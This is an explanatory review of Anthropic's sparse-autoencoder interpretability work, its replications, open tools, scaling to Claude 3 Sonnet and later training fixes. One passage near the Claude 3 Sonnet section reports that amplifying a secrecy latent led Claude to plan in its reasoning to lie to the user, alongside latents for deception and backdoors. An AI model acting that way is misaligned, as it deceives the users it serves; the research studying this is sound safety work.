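# Reception, replications and influence of Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity"

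## What the 2023 paper claimed and how it tested it

*Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023 by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, is a paper in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms of its internal parts. The researchers took a very small language model and trained a second network on its internal activity. They reported that the second network split this activity into thousands of parts, most of which a person could describe in a few words.

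### Neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. The MLP's hidden units are called neurons, and each outputs a number called its activation. The obvious way to study the network is to find what makes each neuron activate.

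Interpreting a neural network one neuron at a time works poorly because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in Anthropic's small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older image classifier, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, while a monosemantic unit would respond to only one thing.

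A possible explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to check by hand. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is Korean", though Elhage and colleagues found the word hard to define and did not settle on one definition. If every feature had its own neuron, 512 neurons could represent only 512 features. The superposition hypothesis is that a network instead represents each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern of activation spread over many neurons. This lets it represent more features than it has neurons, because a space with many dimensions has room for far more almost-perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. The drawback is interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active too. If features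 are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, overlapping features are seldom active together and interference causes few problems.

In their simplest experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a model to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the model kept the two most important and dropped the other three, but when they were sparse, meaning rarely present, it stored the others too by letting their directions overlap.

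Anthropic tried to prevent polysemantic neurons by training models differently, but the neurons were polysemantic even in models where only one could fire at a time. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a small calculation. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token, and a model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the token after A with certainty but must split its probability equally among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron. Anthropic therefore turned to decomposing the activations of an ordinary model after training.

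### How the sparse autoencoder works

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The report showed that a very simple network could recover known features from synthetic data, but a trial on a small language model was inconclusive. Bricken and colleagues credit the Conjecture team with focusing on this approach while Anthropic was still exploring it as one of several.

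An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. Here the input $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of 512 neuron activations at one token. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

The first equation, the encoder, subtracts a learned offset $\mathbf{b}_d$, multiplies by a weight matrix $W_e$ and adds a bias $\mathbf{b}_e$. The ReLU function then sets negative numbers to zero. The result $\mathbf{f}$ has one entry for each hidden unit of the SAE. Bricken and colleagues call these units features. Many later authors call them latents, a term that leaves open whether they match anything the model itself represents.

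The second equation is the decoder. Each latent has its own column in $W_d$, a direction of length one in the space of neurons. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, sums the results and adds back the offset to give the rebuilt activations $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The full set of directions is the "dictionary", which is why the paper calls the whole procedure dictionary learning.

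Training minimises a loss, averaged over all the activation vectors in the dataset. For a single vector, with $j$ running over the neurons and $i$ over the latents, it is

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i$$

The squared error rewards an accurate copy. Alone it would achieve nothing, since an SAE with 512 latents could copy its input perfectly by giving each neuron one latent, and the researcher would get the polysemantic neurons straight back. The second term, the L1 penalty, charges for the sum of the latents' activations, so a solution that explains each token with a handful of latents comes out cheaper. The number that researchers actually want to keep low is L0, the average count of latents active on a token, but a count changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. The coefficient λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for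 sparsity. Fixing the directions at length one closes a loophole: otherwise the SAE could shrink all its activations, lengthen the directions to compensate, and avoid the penalty. (The L1 penalty also pulls down the activations of latents that should be on, a fault that later work set out to repair.)

Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) over more powerful algorithms partly because it can be trained on billions of examples, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the language model cannot recover from its own activations. An SAE encoder has roughly the same form as an MLP layer, so the two should have a similar ability to recover features.

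Because of the ReLU, a latent that outputs zero on every token gets no gradient and cannot recover, which wastes part of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues therefore "resampled" these dead latents. At four points early in training, they found the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps and pointed each one at an example that the SAE was reconstructing badly. They gave each of these latents small encoder weights so that it would fire weakly at first and cause little disruption. Resampling increased the number of latents that seemed interpretable, but it also caused sudden spikes in the loss. By the April 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's series of informal research notes, the team had dropped resampling because fewer than 1% of latents died under a revised training recipe.

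### What the tests found

"Towards Monosemanticity" studied a one-layer transformer, with an attention block followed by an MLP of 512 neurons. Anthropic trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and then trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents. Most of the analysis concerns one run with 4,096 latents, eight per neuron. In that run, 168 latents were dead and another 292 formed an "ultralow density" group, firing on fewer than one token in a million. Almost none of the latents in such ultralow density groups had a discernible meaning. Anthropic excluded both the dead and the ultralow density latents, so the interpretability results cover only the remaining 3,636.

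Because the model has only one layer, the MLP feeds almost directly into the prediction, and a researcher can estimate from the weights which next tokens a latent makes more likely. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that directions are easier to find in a model this close to linear, and that the result might not carry over to deeper models. To address this concern, they cite other groups' work on multilayer models, including a parallel paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

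"Towards Monosemanticity" first examined a few latents closely, choosing ones that were easy to check. The best known fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% at high activations. The latent misses some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", where a different latent fires instead. No neuron is equivalent to this latent. The neuron whose activity tracks it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

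The authors then tested how the latent affected the model's output. Subtracting its contribution from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. Fixing it at its maximum value while the model was continuing a list of numbers made the model produce Arabic script. These two experiments are stronger evidence than the activation statistics, because the SAE was trained only on the MLP's activations, with no information about their effect on the output. If the latent merely reflected a pattern in the text, there would be no reason to expect it to push the predictions in the matching direction.

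To test whether typical latents were as clear as the hand-picked examples, co-author Adam Jermyn scored a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The 14-point rubric covered confidence in an interpretation, how well the activating tokens and the promoted next tokens fitted it, and how specific it was. Jermyn scored examples from the whole range of activation strengths, since a polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning if only its strongest examples are inspected. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis. The gap is very large, but the result comes from one scorer with a stake in the outcome and a total of 162 latents and neurons.

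Automated tests covered far more latents and neurons. Anthropic's Claude 2 read examples of the activity of each, wrote an explanation, and used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. Claude 2 also predicted which next tokens each should promote, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

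Bricken and colleagues also ran a control experiment, because an SAE might find tidy categories that exist in the text whatever the model has learned. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which keeps the same numbers but destroys what the model learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents fired on one particular token, and they could make little sense of the rest. Human scoring favoured the real model, but latents from the shuffled model had the higher median score on the automated activation test, because "fires on this one word" is an easy explanation to write and to predict from. Bricken and colleagues conclude that training creates richer structure than the text alone would supply, and the human scores and the interventions support that. But a high automated score cannot by itself show that a latent reflects anything the model learned.

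"Towards Monosemanticity" also tested whether the latents would appear in another model. The researchers trained a second transformer from a different random seed, fitted an SAE to it, and looked for each latent's closest match. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.72, against 0.46 for matched neurons. The Arabic latent and its match had a correlation of 0.91. This is decent evidence that the latents are more than accidents of one training run. It is weaker evidence about whether they belong to the model or to the data, because both transformers had the same architecture and learned from the same text. The paper calls this similarity the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose comment Anthropic published with the paper, had by then found interpretable latents in a different one-layer model.

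### How much of the model the latents explain

The last test asks how much of the MLP's work survives if the SAE stands in for it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, give the usual formula:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Each $H$ is the model's average loss at predicting the next token. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $H_0$ the loss when the MLP layer's activations are all set to zero, and $H^*$ the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them. Bricken and colleagues report 79% for the main run, so if zeroing the activations raised the loss by 1 unit, replacing them with the reconstruction would raise it by 0.21. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, reached 94.5%.

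The 79% figure is not the share of the layer that is understood, because the SAE's output includes every latent, whether or not anybody can interpret it. The baseline is also generous, because a model with its MLP zeroed out performs so badly that almost any reasonable substitute recovers a good part of the loss. The paper's appendix mentions informal experiments in which a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP reached similarly high percentages. And if the model has a long tail of rare features, as the researchers expect, each further percentage point will take more latents than the one before.

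### The authors' reservations

Bricken and colleagues had no satisfactory measure of success. They had hoped to use information theory to judge SAEs by how compactly they described the data, but this measure did not track how interpretable the latents looked. Instead, they inspected latents by hand, counted how often latents fired, checked reconstruction error, and tested on toy data with known answers. They described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues still found no single ideal metric and used eight. They note that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one latent active at a time, yet reveal nothing useful about the model.

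Latents also split as the dictionary grows. With 512 latents, one responds to base64, a scheme for writing binary data as text. With 4,096 there are three: one responds more to letters, one more to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary readable text. With 16,384 there are many more. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic's announcement for general readers, presents dictionary size as a "knob" for viewing the model at coarser or finer resolution. Bricken and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they say that the L1 penalty may be pushing the SAE towards needlessly narrow latents and that the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed question. They take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features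 are only a convenient description, though they regard the match between the two transformers as a point in favour of the first view.

*Towards Monosemanticity* warned that an SAE could cost more to train than the model it was meant to explain, a worry that Conjecture had raised the year before. For an MLP with 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 latents per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters, and many of its latents might be so rare that training would need a large part of the original model's training text. The authors were still optimistic, and Anthropic told general readers that the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science". The widest SAEs gave some reason to doubt this, because most of their latents fell into the ultralow-density group, where they used up capacity and explained almost nothing. The February 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates* describes that as a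 barrier to scaling.

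## Independent replications, open tools and the step to Claude 3 Sonnet

### A parallel result in deeper models

Some evidence that the method works beyond one-layer models appeared a month before Anthropic's paper. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which reported interpretable latents in Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open language models with 6 and 24 layers. Lee Sharkey co-wrote both this paper and the earlier Conjecture report. Cunningham's team and Anthropic's both took the basic idea from that report but otherwise worked separately. Bricken and colleagues described the other team's work as independent, and one of Cunningham's co-authors described the overlap as a form of replication.

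The comparison is informative because the two setups differed. Anthropic decomposed MLP neuron activations, while Cunningham and colleagues mostly decomposed the residual stream, the running vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds to. They also trained each SAE on at most 50 million activation vectors, compared with Anthropic's 8 billion, and a training run took under an hour on one GPU.

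The SAEs themselves differed too. Anthropic's encoder and decoder have separate weight matrices, while Cunningham and colleagues "tied" the two, using a single matrix $M$ for both:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{T}\mathbf{f}$$

With tied weights, the direction that detects a latent is also the one it adds to the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues expected the two directions to be nearly the same even without tying. Tying them halves the memory needed and leaves only one direction to interpret.

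They scored interpretability with an automated test like Anthropic's, in which GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and GPT-3.5 predicted activations from them. They also scored the individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). SAE latents did much better than all of these in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the latents were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. The SAEs may work less well there, but the test may also underrate late latents, because these are often best explained by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see.

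A second experiment tested whether the latents contribute to a specific behaviour. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues ran Pythia-410M on a variant of such a sentence, with a different name in place of Bob's, and recorded the latents' activations. They then ran the original and changed a few latents to the values recorded from the variant. They had to change fewer SAE latents than PCA components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the variant. This is better evidence than the descriptions because it doesn't depend on another language model's judgement.

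On MLP layers, where Anthropic succeeded, Cunningham and colleagues had mixed success. Many latents were more interpretable than neurons, but many were dead. In one dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score. The SAEs' reconstructions also lost a lot of information. When the researchers replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's output, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) rose from 25 to 40.

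### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda repeated Anthropic's experiment more closely in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). He used an open one-layer model with 2,048 neurons, trained on a mixture of web text and Python code. His main SAE had 16,384 latents, or eight per neuron, the same ratio as in Anthropic's main run. He trained it on 2 billion tokens in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. It recovered 92% of the loss, though replacing the MLP's activations with their average would have recovered 25%.

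Nanda's replication supported the central finding. He looked at the first eight latents outside the ultralow-density cluster, and six seemed interpretable. One fired on headlines and other text in title case, and another fired on phrases like "and I" and made "'ll" a more likely next token. The sample was tiny, and Nanda did not present this as a rigorous study, but he used a different model, different training text and his own code.

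Nanda also checked whether the latents simply corresponded to individual neurons. For each latent, he squared the decoder weights and calculated what share of the total came from the largest few. About 4% of latents consisted mainly of one neuron and another 4% of between two and ten. The other 92% were "dense", meaning that their ten largest neurons accounted for less than 35% of the total. This surprised Nanda, who had expected many latents to use only a few neurons. The result supports Anthropic's claim that the interpretable units are mostly patterns spread over many neurons. Individual neurons still mattered somewhat, because the weights were more concentrated on particular neurons than they would be for random directions. Nanda could not rule out that the SAE had learned noisy versions of directions that involve fewer neurons.

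Nanda's results also bear on whether to tie the encoder and decoder weights. The median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was 0.5, where 1 would mean identical and 0 perpendicular. Nanda's explanation is that the decoder direction represents what a feature adds to the activations, while the encoder has to detect the feature and ignore others that point in overlapping directions, which can require a different direction. If superposition is real, some overlap is unavoidable, so he agreed with Anthropic that the weights should not be tied.

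About 60% of Nanda's latents fell into the puzzling ultralow-density cluster, compared with 7% in Anthropic's main run, although his cutoff was one token in 10,000 and Anthropic's was one in a million. He found no truly dead latents. The rare latents did not seem interpretable, and removing all of them lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

The rare latents had almost identical encoder directions, and 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average. On one input, 95% of them fired together. But their decoder directions varied widely, so latents that detected nearly the same thing contributed different things to the reconstruction. When Nanda trained a second SAE from another random seed, its rare latents shared nearly the same encoder direction, with a similarity of 0.96 between the two averages. He took this as a sign that the direction reflects something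 real about the transformer, but he could not work out what it meant. A new SAE forced to avoid the direction still formed a cluster of rare latents, which shared a different direction.

A commenter suggested that these latents were dying and had all settled on the direction that made them fire least, which Nanda found fairly persuasive. A two-layer model trained with the same settings gave dead latents but few ultralow-density ones, so the method does not always produce the cluster. Nanda also disclosed a bug that let the decoder vectors drift from unit length and may have affected his results. These findings mean that a recurring direction is not necessarily a meaningful feature, though they do not undermine the interpretable latents.

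### Tools for outsiders

Nanda released two trained SAEs, a tutorial and what he called a very rough training codebase, so people outside Anthropic could inspect latents without first training an SAE themselves. In December 2023, Sam Marks released more trained dictionaries and *dictionary_learning*, a code library for training new ones.

Joseph Bloom extended this to every layer of a larger model, GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied closely. Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) presented 12 SAEs, developed under the supervision of Nanda and Arthur Conmy in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars mentoring programme. Each SAE had about 25,000 latents, with an average of 12 to 71 active per token, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's output raised the model's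 loss from about 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57. The increase in perplexity from 25 to 40 reported by Cunningham and colleagues corresponds to a rise in loss of 0.47, so Bloom's reconstructions look considerably better, though the models and the test text differ.

The SAEs were also cheap to train. An earlier version with 50,000 latents had taken Bloom 20 hours and perhaps $10. The published ones took about three hours each, partly because he followed training advice from Anthropic and others. He later found an error in his code for reviving dead latents, but still thought the SAEs were quite good. Outsiders could download and load them with a few lines of code. Bloom also supplied pages showing what individual latents respond to, in a format that Callum McDougall had copied from Anthropic.

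Bloom's code grew into Decode Research's *SAELens*, a free library now in its sixth version. With it, a researcher can load a published SAE with a single command, train a new one, or analyse activations from any model written in PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) names David Chanin as the library's developer and lists several newer SAE designs that it supports. In April 2026, the library gained a benchmark of 16,000 artificial features whose true directions are known (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Researchers can use it to check whether an SAE finds those directions, which is impossible with a real language model. By July, a growing number of volunteers were contributing to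 the library.

Neuronpedia, a website run by the same organisation, requires no programming. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in 2023 as a game in which players wrote explanations for neurons, and later added latents from Cunningham, Ewart and their co-author Logan Riggs. Visitors can now look up the text on which a latent fires, search more than 50 million latents and other directions by meaning, and change a latent's activation to see what the model writes. The site also covers recent models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists 14 new SAEs for models with up to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 4, Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. In November 2026, the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced the addition of 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

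Bricken and colleagues had mentioned that the method could also apply to attention outputs, but they did not try it. Riggs made an early attempt. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Connor Kissane and colleagues, including Conmy and Nanda, then reported a detailed study that found interpretable latents in attention outputs too. By mid-2024, researchers had applied SAEs to the residual stream, the MLPs and the attention layers, though still mostly in small models.

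### Scaling to Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so it takes less compute to work with, and they expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. Hoagy Cunningham, who had joined the project by then, ran the tests showing that the residual stream was a workable choice for Sonnet.

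At this size, a badly chosen training run wastes a lot of compute. The compute needed is roughly proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, a wider SAE means a shorter run. Templeton and colleagues trained many SAEs with different combinations of latents and steps and recorded which gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute. The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law, meaning that each doubling of compute cut it by about the same proportion. The best numbers of latents and steps also followed power laws, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster. The team used these trends to choose the number of steps for the 34-million-latent run.

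These "scaling laws" made training predictable, which partly justified Anthropic's earlier remark that the remaining obstacle was engineering. However, they predict only the training loss. Templeton and colleagues found that latents tended to be interpretable when the loss was low, but had little confidence that the loss was the best measure.

In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million of the largest SAE's 34 million latents working.

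Many of the working latents were much more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One fires on mistakes in computer code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on misspellings in ordinary English. When the researchers increased its activation on correct code, the model produced a false error message. The best-known latent fires on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, even though Anthropic had trained the SAE only on text.

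To test what this latent does, Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream at each token into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error. They fixed the bridge latent at ten times its highest observed activation, recomputed the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged, and let the model continue. When asked about itself, Claude identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers had interpreted the latent using only the inputs that activate it, and its effect matched that interpretation in a conversation where it was otherwise inactive. This is the same kind of evidence as the Arabic experiment gave for the one-layer model, but from a commercial system. The experiment is weaker evidence of what the latent ordinarily does than of what it can do, because interesting effects usually required activations outside the normal range.

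The latent's name also makes it sound more specific than it is. It activates more weakly on other landmarks and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, by a researcher whose team had been training SAEs of almost the same design eight months earlier, estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that the name fits fewer than 10% of the latent's activations.

Templeton and colleagues also tested random examples, since hand-picked ones can mislead. They repeated the 2023 paper's automated test on 100 latents and 100 MLP neurons, this time using Claude 3 Opus, and the latents again scored significantly higher. For 82% of the latents they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. The SAE had therefore not merely rediscovered neurons, which agrees with Nanda's finding for his one-layer model.

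The SAEs still missed many concepts that the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept got its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. As a rough rule, an SAE with $N$ working latents has an even chance of including a concept that appears once in every $N$ tokens. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding everything. They expected that finding a full set of latents for every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training Claude had, a problem that "Towards Monosemanticity" had warned about.

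The latents that drew most attention concerned safety. Some responded to deception, hidden "backdoors" in software, or biological weapons, and adjusting several of them changed the model's behaviour as expected. With a secrecy latent turned up, for example, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. Templeton and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. Human writing contains many stories about lying, so a model trained on it can have a latent for the concept without lying in normal use. The researchers also said they had not shown any of these latents to be useful for safety.

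## Faults in the training method and the repairs by OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Many researchers accepted the aim of *Towards Monosemanticity* but found many faults in its training method. The L1 penalty made latents' activations too small, many latents died in wide SAEs, and the reconstructed activations lost much of the information the language model needed. During 2024, teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind replaced the parts they held responsible, and Anthropic also revised the method.

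### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty is meant to switch off latents that contribute little, but it also charges for every unit of activation in the latents that stay on. Take an SAE with a single latent whose direction is already correct, and an input of true size $a$ along that direction. Training looks for the activation $f$ that minimises

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. With λ = 0.4, a true value of 1 becomes 0.8. The copy is less accurate, but the total loss is 0.36 instead of the 0.40 for a perfect copy, so training favours the smaller value. True values below 0.2 become zero. The penalty subtracts the same amount from strong and weak activations, so weak ones lose a larger share.

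Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived this result in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* and looked for the effect in Pythia-70M. In every layer but the last, the SAE's reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the activations they were meant to copy. The simple derivation predicts that how often a latent fires should make no difference to the effect, but in the trained SAEs it clearly did.

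To repair the fault, they gave each latent in a finished SAE an adjustable scaling factor, then trained these factors and the decoder further without the sparsity penalty. They froze the encoder because retraining it made far more latents fire. The repair brought modest gains, cutting the squared error by 9% and removing 24% of the increase in perplexity that the SAE caused.

Anthropic had tried replacing the L1 penalty with a tanh penalty, which penalizes weak activations much as L1 does but levels off for strong ones. The resulting SAEs recovered more of the loss at a given L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Many fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. The team could not correct this and set the idea aside.

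### Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs

At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, started from the observation that the encoder does two jobs. It decides whether a latent is active, which is where a sparsity penalty belongs, and it estimates how active the latent is, where the penalty only introduces bias. Their Gated SAE separates the two:

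$$\mathbf{f} = \mathbb{1}\left[W_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}} > 0\right] \odot \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}}\right)$$

The left-hand factor is a gate, either 1 or 0 for each latent. The right-hand factor gives each latent's strength, and ⊙ multiplies the two factors separately for each latent. Both factors use the same encoder directions, but each factor has its own scale and bias, so the change adds only two parameters per latent.

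Training the gate takes care because its jump from 0 to 1 has no useful slope. The team applied the L1 penalty to the positive part of the number the gate compares with zero, and added a loss term that penalizes poor reconstruction from these values alone. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that it cannot distort the dictionary.

Gated SAEs need up to 50% more compute to train, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared them with ordinary SAEs that had 50% more latents. In Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model, the Gated SAEs gave better reconstructions with the same average number of active latents. At many of the places tested, they needed half as many active latents to recover the same share of the loss. They also showed almost no shrinkage.

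But a further experiment showed that shrinkage had not been the main problem. When the team froze the directions in an ordinary SAE and retrained only the latents' strengths, shrinkage went away but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. The L1 penalty had apparently led SAEs to learn worse directions too, which would explain why Wright and Sharkey's repair achieved so little. This is the more serious fault, since researchers try to interpret the directions. Still, when human raters judged 342 latents without knowing which kind of SAE each came from, the Gated ones did only slightly better, and the difference could have been due to chance.

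OpenAI dropped the penalty entirely. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted an older design, the k-sparse autoencoder, whose encoder is

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{TopK}(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d))$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimises only the squared error. A researcher who wants 32 active latents per token sets $k$ to 32. Previously, they would have had to try several values of λ and measure the L0 each one produced.

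In GPT-2 Small, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs at the same L0, and their advantage grew with the number of latents. With about 33,000 latents, TopK SAEs performed about as well as Gated SAEs. To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues fixed which latents were active and searched for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. These values were higher on average than the encoder's for ReLU SAEs, but not for TopK SAEs. As in DeepMind's experiment, correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two designs, here ReLU and TopK.

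Some evidence suggested that TopK latents were also easier to explain. OpenAI used an automatic method to describe latents as short patterns of tokens. The patterns matched over 1.5 times as many of the activations of TopK latents as of ReLU latents, with only slightly more false alarms. But TopK uses exactly $k$ latents on every token, however simple or complicated the text, and Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal.

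DeepMind's next design lets the number vary. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues gave each latent a learned threshold θ:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When a feature is absent, the encoder's value for its latent is usually low but often still above zero, and an ordinary ReLU passes these false positives through. Lowering the encoder's bias would remove them, but it would also lower the true activations. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold θ to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

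The team trained the SAE on squared error plus λ times L0, the number of active latents. The 2023 method avoided L0 because a count has no slope. A tiny change in the threshold θ usually doesn't change the loss on a given token, but it does change the average loss over many tokens, because a few of them have values close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated the slope of that average from the tokens whose values fell within a narrow window around θ, and used it to train the thresholds by ordinary gradient methods.

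The DeepMind team compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, using about 131,000 latents at three depths in the model. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently damaged the model's predictions less than Gated SAEs did, and they matched or slightly beat TopK. They also took less compute to train than either. Five raters found the three kinds of latent similarly interpretable. The team called the result a "mild improvement", which seems right. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such latents had made Anthropic's tanh penalty unworkable, but here they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

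Later comparisons haven't produced a clear winner. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, concludes that researchers cannot rank these designs by reconstruction alone. It cites BatchTopK, which shares out a fixed number of active latents across a batch of tokens and reconstructs better than TopK, but has mixed results against JumpReLU. The survey also cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, where TopK found 98.4% of the features with $k$ set to 20 but only 23.4% with $k$ set to 50. Being able to choose $k$ directly is less useful if a poor choice can do that much harm.

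### Dead latents

In February 2024, Anthropic offered an explanation for the cluster of rare latents that Nanda had found, which shared nearly the same encoder direction. These latents put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset.

The proposed explanation is that the latents never found a useful decoder direction. Whenever one fired, it added to the loss, so training pushed it to fire less and drove its weights on most neurons towards zero. The weakly active neurons were an exception because the 2023 SAE subtracts an offset from its input, which leaves them with a nearly constant, nonzero value. A weight of the opposite sign on such a neuron works like a negative bias, so each push to fire less made that weight larger. On this account, Nanda was right that the shared direction reflected something real about the transformer, but it was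 not a feature, and the L1 penalty had killed the latents before they became useful.

Anthropic reported that resampling, the 2023 remedy for dead latents, could still leave more than half the latents dead in very large SAEs, and proposed "ghost grads" (ghost gradients) instead. This method runs the SAE a second time using only the dead latents, replacing the ReLU with an exponential function so that they always receive a gradient. It then scales down their combined output and adds a loss term that trains them to match the part of the activation that the other latents failed to reconstruct. Early trials left very few dead latents, and often none, but the method roughly doubled the compute.

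A month later, Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its implementation of the method had treated every latent as dead at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, and the method made little difference on larger models. By April, Anthropic had dropped both the method and resampling. The revised recipe started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, raised λ gradually from zero, let decoder directions have any length, and multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder direction. The team reported no problems with up to a few million latents, but most latents still died in the widest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet.

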